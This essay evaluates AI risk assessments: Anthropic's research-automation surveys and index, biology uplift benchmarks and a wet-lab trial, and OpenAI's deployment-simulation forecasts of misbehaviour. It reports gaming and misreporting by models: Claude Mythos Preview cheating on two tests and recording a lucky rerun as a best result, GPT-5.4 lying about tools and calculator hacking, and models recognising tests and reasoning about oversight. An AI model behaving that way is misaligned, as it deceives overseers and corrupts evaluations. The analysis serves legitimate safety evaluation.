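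The trial measured productivity rather than risk, but it found that developers overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake in the Opus 4.6 survey, they would have been too ready to think that the model could replace a researcher, and most of them still said it couldn't. That error would strengthen Anthropic's conclusion. METR's concerns about framing and follow-up would weaken it, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

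The trial raises more doubts about claims of how much faster AI makes people work. The same 16 staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. A range that wide suggests that they had different ideas of what they were estimating, although people doing different jobs will also benefit by different amounts. In a podcast interview released the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%.

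### The next model

Anthropic ran another survey for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, before METR published its review. Of 18 participants, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would lower these numbers, as one had after the previous survey, but didn't hold one.

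Skipping the follow-up avoided the one-sided corrections, but assuming their result in advance is little better. The raw numbers also barely changed, even though Anthropic judged that the new model's gains were above the previous trend. Five out of 18 people put Mythos Preview at or near the threshold, compared with five out of 16 for Opus 4.6. Perhaps staff had raised their standards, or the samples were too small to show a real change. Either way, a survey that gives almost the same result for a clearly stronger model is a poor way to detect when a model crosses a threshold.

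The tests were no better than the survey at showing whether Mythos Preview could replace a researcher. The model beat the pass marks on nearly all of them and cheated on two. On one, it moved the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed. On the other, it found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded those runs and had people check the best scores.

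By this time Anthropic had also changed its threshold. A model now had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate progress, roughly by fitting two years of progress into one. A question about replacing one junior researcher no longer matched that threshold.

The finding that Mythos Preview fell short was close to a purely unaided estimate. It rested mainly on the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. Anthropic believed this was an informed decision but admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

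Anthropic described a few of the model's failures to give outsiders some idea of the basis for the assessment. In one, while trying to make a program faster, the model ran about 160 further experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, until it got a lucky measurement that it recorded as a new best. In another, a user caught four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, some after asking it to check its facts.

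These examples illustrate what the officer meant, but they can't show how often such failures happen, because Anthropic searched for failures and didn't report how many tasks went well. Human researchers also sometimes chase lucky measurements, so the relevant comparison is between the model's failure rate and theirs.

Anthropic did have one new score, an index that combines results from hundreds of benchmarks to track how quickly its models are improving. The company attributed a recent faster rise in the index to causes other than AI doing the research, and added that any AI contribution would have come from earlier models, not from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this argument backward, because if weaker models had already sped up the research, a stronger one should speed it up more. Redwood, which does research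 on AI safety, considered this a small or moderate problem. A score like this can give reason for concern, but people still have to judge what caused the change.

### The fourfold figure

Redwood objected mainly to another figure in the same document, Anthropic's report that staff put their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about four times. gentic.news likewise describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff in which the median estimate was about four times the output. Redwood's own guess, made with low confidence, was about 1.55 times.

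Much of the disagreement may come from what people mean by productivity. A researcher who uses AI to write ten analyses in one afternoon instead of four might reasonably report a fourfold gain. But if she would have written only two of them without AI, the other eight were probably worth less to her, and her research hasn't gone four times as fast.

Redwood prefers a stricter definition, which measures the value of AI assistance by how much faster all of a company's employees would have to work without AI, at everything including meetings and thinking, for the company to be indifferent to giving it up. If Anthropic's fourfold figure meant this, Redwood would expect AI to automate AI research much sooner than it now expects.

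The next step is to work out how much faster AI progress would be as a whole. Redwood uses a simple model, in which research depends on labour and on the computing power available for experiments:

research speed = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If labour becomes four times as fast and computing power stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. That gives:

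overall speed = 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

A true fourfold gain would bring Anthropic close to the doubling it treats as dramatic acceleration. If the gain is 1.55 times, as Redwood guesses, the same calculation gives an overall speed of about 1.18 times the original.

The result depends heavily on the exponent for labour. Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.3, a fourfold gain makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, while at 0.7 it makes it about 2.1 times as fast, which would already exceed Anthropic's threshold.

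Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Under Redwood's model, the figure is about 5-fold, and Redwood understands that another public model, from the AI Futures Project, would give about 8-fold. These estimates differ by far more than any plausible error in counting the survey answers. Until Anthropic explains how it converts productivity gains into faster progress, outsiders can't tell how close a fourfold gain would bring it to the threshold.

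Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the survey question, say how long people spent answering it, and give the views of named leaders using a precise definition. Anthropic later released more detail about the survey in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Redwood also wanted a third party to run such surveys, and preferred hearing from employees who had thought carefully about the definitions to hearing from a representative sample.

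That preference differs from METR's request for a larger sample. A few well-informed people can probably answer a subtle question better, but a company can influence the answer by choosing who counts as well informed. Redwood's figure is also an unaided estimate, based partly on conversations with Anthropic employees. Neither Redwood nor Anthropic had measured the speed-up directly.

By August 2026 Anthropic was less confident that the risk was small. Its Risk Report that month said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reported that the company saw signs of acceleration in models' ability to do research. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the best task-based tests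 were saturated and says the risk rating for automated research stayed at "low", although the February report had put it at "very low".

### A score for how much of the research Claude does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which is closer to a scored assessment than the staff survey. The index estimates how much of the company's AI research its own models carry out, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part in a task, to level 5, where it works with no human involvement. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

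Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above level 3, at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

The February figure only loosely supports the conclusion of the Opus 4.6 survey. A model that led under 1% of the work was not replacing many researchers, but Anthropic asked staff what the model could do after three months of improvements, while the index records what people were using Claude for.

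An index like this has clear advantages over asking 16 people for their impressions. Anthropic can repeat it every month, and a change from 1% to 26% is much easier to interpret than one from five out of 16 to five out of 18. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index also draws on records of real work, including Slack messages and other internal documents.

But the index doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If it represents shares of working time, and the 26% that Claude leads took no time while everything else stayed the same, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be lower, because people still have to supervise, or higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest. The index also doesn't give a probability of harm.

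Anthropic's own models also do the rating. A model might give AI too much credit for a task or miss human decisions that never appeared in a Slack thread, and it could make the same mistake every month. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The company plans to let independent evaluators work inside it and monitor measures such as this one. The evaluators could start by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then publishing how often the two agree.

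## Biological risk as judged by experts, benchmarks and a laboratory trial

Nobody could check the opinions of Anthropic's staff against a measured result, but a laboratory trial provides one for biology. Experts have forecast how much AI would help untrained people with laboratory work, and AI models have taken the same virology test as human virologists. In the trial, held in the summer of 2025, researchers counted how many of 153 beginners succeeded at laboratory work with and without AI. The test scores and most of the forecasts suggested that AI would help a lot, but about as many people finished the work without AI as with it.

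This research is motivated by the concern that AI could give many more people the skills to make a dangerous virus. Besides written instructions, a virologist needs tacit knowledge, such as how to tell whether cells are healthy by looking at them. People mostly learn this through practice or from a mentor. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it.

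### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test is a benchmark of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. An answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones, so someone guessing on a question with six statements would be right about once in 64 tries. The test's makers recruited 36 expert virologists, who averaged 22.1%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

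In 2025 the benchmark's makers reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the experts' average. METR notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

Scores have risen since then. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, found in April 2026 that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any expert's score. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to beat them all. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model a score of about 54% in June. In September OpenAI reported 55.78% for GPT-6 Astra, or 63.11% if every refusal counts as correct. The second figure is an upper bound, because the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong.

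These scores still separate stronger models from weaker ones, so the test isn't strictly saturated. But like the research tasks that Opus 4.6 passed, it can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, and a gain of a few points is little evidence of what a beginner could do with a model's help.

OpenAI is similarly cautious about its own results. A model meets its "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. The company assumes that learning laboratory skills is one of the main obstacles, so it runs four tests of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. Astra passed three, two of which may be saturated. On the fourth, which involves correcting faulty laboratory procedures, it scored 41.36%, below the pass mark of 54%, the level of a strong scientist. OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution and added that laboratory trials might change that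 conclusion.

### What the experts expected

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The superforecasters were generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Both groups then estimated the chance again, assuming that AI had reached particular capabilities.

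In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Several other capabilities raised the estimate about as much, and the generalists gave similar answers.

Most experts expected AI to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030. When the Institute and SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median forecast was therefore more than five years too late. AI had probably also reached a second capability on the list, strong performance on long written questions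 about biological threats.

Nobody can yet check the risk estimates themselves. A 2028 without such an epidemic would barely help, because that outcome is almost as likely under a forecast of 1.5% as under one of 0.3%. At a constant risk of 1.5% a year, the average wait for such an epidemic would be 67 years.

The experts also expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. This estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. So even a correct forecast of what AI can do would not be enough to judge the risk of a release, because the risk also depends heavily on what other people do in response.

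### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The team, mostly from the research nonprofit Active Site, recruited 153 people, mainly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

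Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. Three "core" tasks stood in for the main steps of making a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff provided a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants had to work out which materials they needed. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

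Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or making it more than two and a half times as high. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

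The trial was also too small to detect effects reliably when so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but AI could still have made a smaller difference.

The individual tasks give a slightly different picture. These are the success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

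| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants, although the difference in growing cells came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at that task, compared with 63% of the other group, which was a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner.

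Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who never starts a task also fails all its later steps, so an early lead tends to reappear in the later steps.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterwards, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, it fits the rest of the evidence, and I think mid-2025 models probably gave beginners modest help.

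### Much larger gains on a computer

A study of similar models found far more uplift on question-answering tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI did better than those with only the internet on seven of the eight benchmarks.

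With AI, novices' accuracy rose about three and a half times, from roughly 5% to more than 17%. This is a very large gain, but the study's headline overstates it by describing novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is a ratio of odds. A novice who is right 5% of the time has odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which corresponds to being right about 18% of the time.

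On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical virology questions, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Expert virologists working without AI scored 22.2%, lower than the novices who used it.

The study has weaknesses. Ten participants switched between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern rather than at random. Some participants had tested AI models before, and everyone knew whether they were using AI. But none of this looks large enough to explain a gain from 5% to 27.7%.

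The choice of models doesn't explain the gap between the two studies either, because participants in both could use o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The gap more likely exists because answering a question about a failed experiment is much easier than making the experiment work.

A model's benchmark score can also overstate how well a beginner will do with its help, even on the same questions. On a molecular biology benchmark, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25.3%.

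In the laboratory, the models frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and materials. An expert can often see that a suggestion is wrong, but a beginner may spend a week following it. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but was about as likely to ask for the right ones. Forty percent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a video than from a description.

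Hong and colleagues found that people who used the AI models most were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is weak evidence that heavier use doesn't help, because people who are struggling may ask for more help.

People's impressions of AI's usefulness were also unreliable. During the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. In the computer-based study, Zhang and colleagues report that novices were overconfident both with and without AI. When they said they were 100% sure of an answer, they scored about 45% with AI and 35% without it. As with the programmers in METR's productivity trial, these participants' own reports alone would have been a poor basis for estimating uplift.

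### Who predicted the trial's result

Before anyone knew the outcome of the laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared these predictions with the result in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table also includes the rates the trial's designers assumed when they decided how many people to recruit.

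| Source of the estimate | Internet only | With AI | Error, internet only | Error, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 1.4 points | 10.8 points |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% | 5.4 points | 21.8 points |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 23.4 points | 34.8 points |
| The trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 12.2 points | 35.2 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | | |

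The biosecurity experts' median estimates fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every group overestimated how many people would succeed and expected AI to help. The designers had consulted experts and run pilot tests, but their estimates were also far too high.

Chance in the trial could explain some of these errors. Because there were so few successes, a standard calculation can only place the true success rate for this kind of beginner at roughly 3% to 14% without AI and 2% to 13% with it. The superforecasters' estimate of 8% without AI is within the range, and their 16% with AI is slightly above it. The virologists' estimates of 30% and 40% are far above both ranges.

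The superforecasters' lead over the experts is less certain than it looks from the medians. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any of the comparisons they tested between groups. When they repeatedly redrew the sample, the three groups stayed in the same order more than 75% of the time, so the ranking is more likely right than wrong. But predictions of one trial by 17 virologists are too little evidence to conclude that virologists are generally poor forecasters.

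The virologists' largest mistake seems to have been overestimating how well untrained people would do in a laboratory, perhaps because experts forget how hard they once found the basics. They may have been less wrong about AI. Their medians imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, close to the pooled estimate of 1.32 for the three core tasks, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. However, dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what people believed, and the pooled estimate is uncertain.

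Parry and colleagues ranked all the forecasters on 12 questions with known answers, and the top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This group's initial estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, this time knowing the result of the trial. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% overall, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the top forecasters. The estimates also moved closer together, partly because respondents had seen one another's forecasts.

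A small revision was reasonable, because the chance of an outbreak also depends on how many people want to cause one, whether they can get the materials, and how often laboratories have accidents (the question included accidental releases). The respondents thought uplift would raise the risk, but less than proportionally. If a future trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk would roughly double, to 0.7%.

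That 0.3% starting point is hard to reconcile with the Institute's earlier study, in which experts said the risk would be 1.5% once AI matched a top team on the virology test. AI had done so months before the second survey, and the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, but the median was still 0.3%. The two surveys asked different people, which may explain some of the difference. People may also overestimate how much a test result will worry them. A company that plans its safeguards around such conditional forecasts should ask the same experts again once the condition is met.

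The experts' errors in the two studies went in opposite directions, so no simple correction would fix both. The forecasters expected AI to match virologists on a test more than five years later than it did, but expected it to help beginners in the laboratory much more than it did. Raising every forecast of AI's abilities to correct the first error would have made the second one larger.

The forecasters' accuracy can't be compared with the benchmark's because nobody had set a rule in advance for turning a score of 43.8% into a number of beginners who would succeed. A reader who took o3's lead over virologists as a sign that beginners would now succeed in large numbers would have been badly wrong, but the error would have been in the reader's own unaided estimate. With results from several trials, researchers could fit such a rule and compare its predictions with those of superforecasters,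 but they have only one trial.

### What the trial could not show

The trial is a much better guide to what beginners can do than written questions are, but it doesn't show how many people would misuse those skills or whether they would succeed. Its conditions could make the estimate too high or too low for a real attempt. Participants had a stocked laboratory and models without safety filters, which made the work easier, but they had only eight weeks and weren't allowed to study at home, which made it harder. Hong and colleagues also simplified some of the tasks and kept them separate, so completing all three would not prove that someone could carry out a whole project.

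The result applies only to novices. Trained biologists could ask better questions and notice more of a model's mistakes, so AI might help them more with the work they still find hard. METR, where one of the trial's senior authors works, points out that a trial with experts would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

The models in the trial are also out of date. It ended in August 2025, and newer models score more than ten points higher on the virology test. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. After seeing it, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These are cautious forecasts. Forecasters in this field have recently been much too slow to predict what models can do, and they may have reacted too strongly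 to one disappointing result.

Timing limits how much trials like this can help with release decisions. A developer may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while this trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run. It cost $1.9 million, which METR considers comparable to a leading biology benchmark. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean in practice, and using benchmarks for releases in between. This would work for models that a company can restrict later, but not for those whose files anyone can download, because the company can't take the files back.

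None of this directly measures how well developers judge their own systems. The experts in the 2025 study came mainly from universities, think tanks and professional networks, and the Institute chose the later group for their knowledge of virology or biosecurity, or for their forecasting records. A developer's staff have usually spent more time with the model and may have seen versions that outsiders haven't. They may also know less about laboratories and have more reason to hope the risk is low. A developer could measure the net effect of these differences by having its staff record predictions before the next trial, alongside those of the virologists and superforecasters.

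## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour, checked after release

The biology forecasters had to wait for an expensive laboratory trial, but a company with a popular chatbot can check some forecasts much more cheaply by counting how often a released model misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI did this for the GPT-5 series. The team's forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous model.

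### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Many safety tests use prompts that somebody wrote or selected because they were likely to cause trouble. OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, uses a random sample of ordinary conversations:

1. The researchers take recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages and discard what followed.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
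3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. An AI model grades each reply against a fixed list of faults. The share of replies with a given fault, its misbehaviour rate, becomes the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader measures the same rates in real conversations with the new model.

For example, a user might have asked the old model to check a long contract. The new model is given the same request and writes its own answer. If, in 20 out of 100,000 such answers, the new model claims to have finished work it never did, the forecast for that fault is 20 per 100,000.

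The method simulates only one reply, so it can't show how the conversation would continue. In preliminary experiments, the team simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. It tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search. All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. The sample excluded business customers, developers who build on OpenAI's models, users of its coding agent Codex, and conversations with attachments, so the rates apply to only part of the models' use.

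### When the team made its forecasts

OpenAI's team forecast misbehaviour rates for three of the four models. It made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, so the GPT-5.4 forecast is the important test of its accuracy.

On 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts and the rules for judging them. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April it registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The team therefore made its main forecasts without knowing the results, but too late to inform the release.

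The team compared the simulation with two alternatives. The first was OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The test covers nine of the 20 categories, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company currently uses it for launch decisions. The second was the no-change baseline, which assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's.

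The registered measure of accuracy was a log score:

score = −[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies in the sample and K is the number that showed the fault. As with the Brier score, lower is better. A forecast that something will almost never happen gets an especially bad log score if it does happen.

Williams and colleagues give the results for both sets of forecasts and for a final version in which they corrected errors. The p-value is the chance of an average result at least this favourable if the simulation were really no better than the alternative:

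| Version | Better than no change | Better than difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The simulation never significantly beat the no-change baseline. The only forecasts made before the release didn't significantly beat the difficult prompts either. The team made the corrections behind the final p-value of 0.047, an apparent narrow win, after seeing the outcomes, and says the result should not count as confirmation.

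Both corrections made the team's method look worse. One fixed a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look worse. The other replaced a mistyped figure for how often the previous model fabricated facts, 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The team deserves credit for reporting these errors and the failure of its main hypothesis.

### Which faults would become more common

A release committee may care more about whether a fault is getting worse than about its exact rate. Across the three forecast releases, the team could compare the simulation with the difficult prompts on 27 changes. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes, compared with seven for the difficult prompts.

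Forecasts based on the difficult prompts were wrong six times, and three of those errors were in one category, extremism. All four models passed every extremism prompt, so the test could not show any change. Without that category, the simulation was still more accurate, with nine of ten forecasts correct compared with seven of ten for the difficult prompts.

The smaller changes were much harder to predict. The simulation got eight of those 14 right and the difficult prompts got nine, which is not much better than chance. Over all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times (74%). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gave the simulation's accuracy as 92%, without mentioning that this figure covers only the 13 large changes.

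Because nobody knows before a release which changes will be large, a committee would want to know how often the simulation is right when it forecasts a large change. By the published rates, it forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in ten of those. That is a good record, but the sample is small and most of the 12 forecasts were retrospective.

### How far off the rates were

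The team also measured each forecast's multiplicative error:

multiplicative error = larger rate / smaller rate

The error is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. If a fault occurs in 10 out of 100,000 replies, forecasts of 5 and 20 per 100,000 both have an error of 2. This measure suits rare faults because a forecast of 1 per 100,000 is a serious mistake if the actual rate is 20 per 100,000, even though the two differ by only 0.019 percentage points.

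OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 across its forecasts, but for GPT-5.4 the no-change baseline, which uses the previous model's rates, also had a median error of about 1.5. Over the three releases, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This mostly shows that the forecasts separate common faults from rare ones, which the previous model's rates also do. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the baseline.

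These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | Previous model | Simulation's forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the best evidence for the simulation method. This behaviour became more than three times as common, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. A forecast of no change would have missed a serious deterioration.

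The simulation came closer than the baseline in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. This is partly because the baseline assumes no change, so it is bound to be nearly right when rates change little. But the simulation also wrongly predicted rises or falls in faults whose rates barely changed.

The log score gives more weight to common faults, so a few categories decided the main result. The simulation lost more on fabricated facts and calculator hacking than it gained on lying about tools. It would have beaten the baseline on average if the team had left out fabricated facts, but leaving out the worst category would improve any method's average.

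The study compares scoring methods with each other. Its main text and appendices contain no predictions by OpenAI's staff, so it can't show whether any of the methods beats a person's unaided estimate. The no-change baseline gives a rough idea of how hard that would be, because an employee who predicted no change in all 20 forecasts would have matched the simulation on the registered measure. Real employees might have done better or worse, and OpenAI could find out by asking a few of them to make 20 forecasts before the next release.

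### The miss on calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser to do a sum but behaves as though it had searched for something. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to do what earned rewards in training instead of what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2:

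35.2 / 1.7 ≈ 21

The forecast was too low by a factor of about 21, while the no-change baseline, the previous model's rate of 11.0, was too low by a factor of 3.2. OpenAI had predicted that the fault would almost disappear, but it became about three times as common.

To find the cause, the team ran GPT-5.4 on a sample of its real conversations from after the release. Because these contained the messages users had actually sent it, any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment. The team also compared GPT-5.4's replies to these conversations with its replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations, to isolate the effect of changes in what users asked.

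Faults in the environment caused most of the largest errors, including this one. Without those faults, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was generating replies with different software from that used to serve real users, and they say they have since fixed this.

That is encouraging, because software is easier to fix than unpredictable users. Tools will remain difficult, though, because the web pages a model searches or the files it edits may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems would solve that problem but could cause the damage the forecast is supposed to warn about.

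Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions after release. Williams and colleagues think using only the most recent conversations might have reduced their forecasting errors.

### Why difficult prompts and obvious tests mislead

A test built from difficult prompts exaggerates how often a model fails in real use. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe reply to 21% of the difficult harassment prompts but to 0.063% of real messages, a rate about 330 times lower. OpenAI doesn't claim the two rates are comparable, and a difficult test is still useful for finding weaknesses.

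Test results can also move in the opposite direction to the real rate. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on test prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. This can happen when a model improves on ordinary requests but gets worse at the much smaller number that earlier models failed on.

To turn the difficult-prompt results into forecasts, the team fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. This improves on the biology studies, which had no rule for converting a benchmark score into a prediction, but three points are very few for fitting a line. GPT-5.4 passed every prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, and the line gave a forecast of 0.7 cases per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4. Non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism accounted for nearly all of the simulation's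 average advantage over this test. A better conversion rule might have reduced that advantage.

Tests that people write from scratch have a further problem, which is that models can tell they are tests. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test, and they used other automated monitors to search the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought it was in a test, or that it was thinking about how its overseers would judge it:

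| | Real use | Simulation | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the model calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

Scheming tests look for signs that a model would deceive people or work against them. The copy also recognised ordinary coding and mathematics tests at least 98.9% of the time, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions. In those tests, the model never mentioned in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test, so recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it while working.

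The simulation came much closer to real use, and models were slightly less suspicious in it than in real conversations. A reply to the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because unexpected tool errors make models suspicious, and such errors are rarer when the simulation doesn't imitate the tools.

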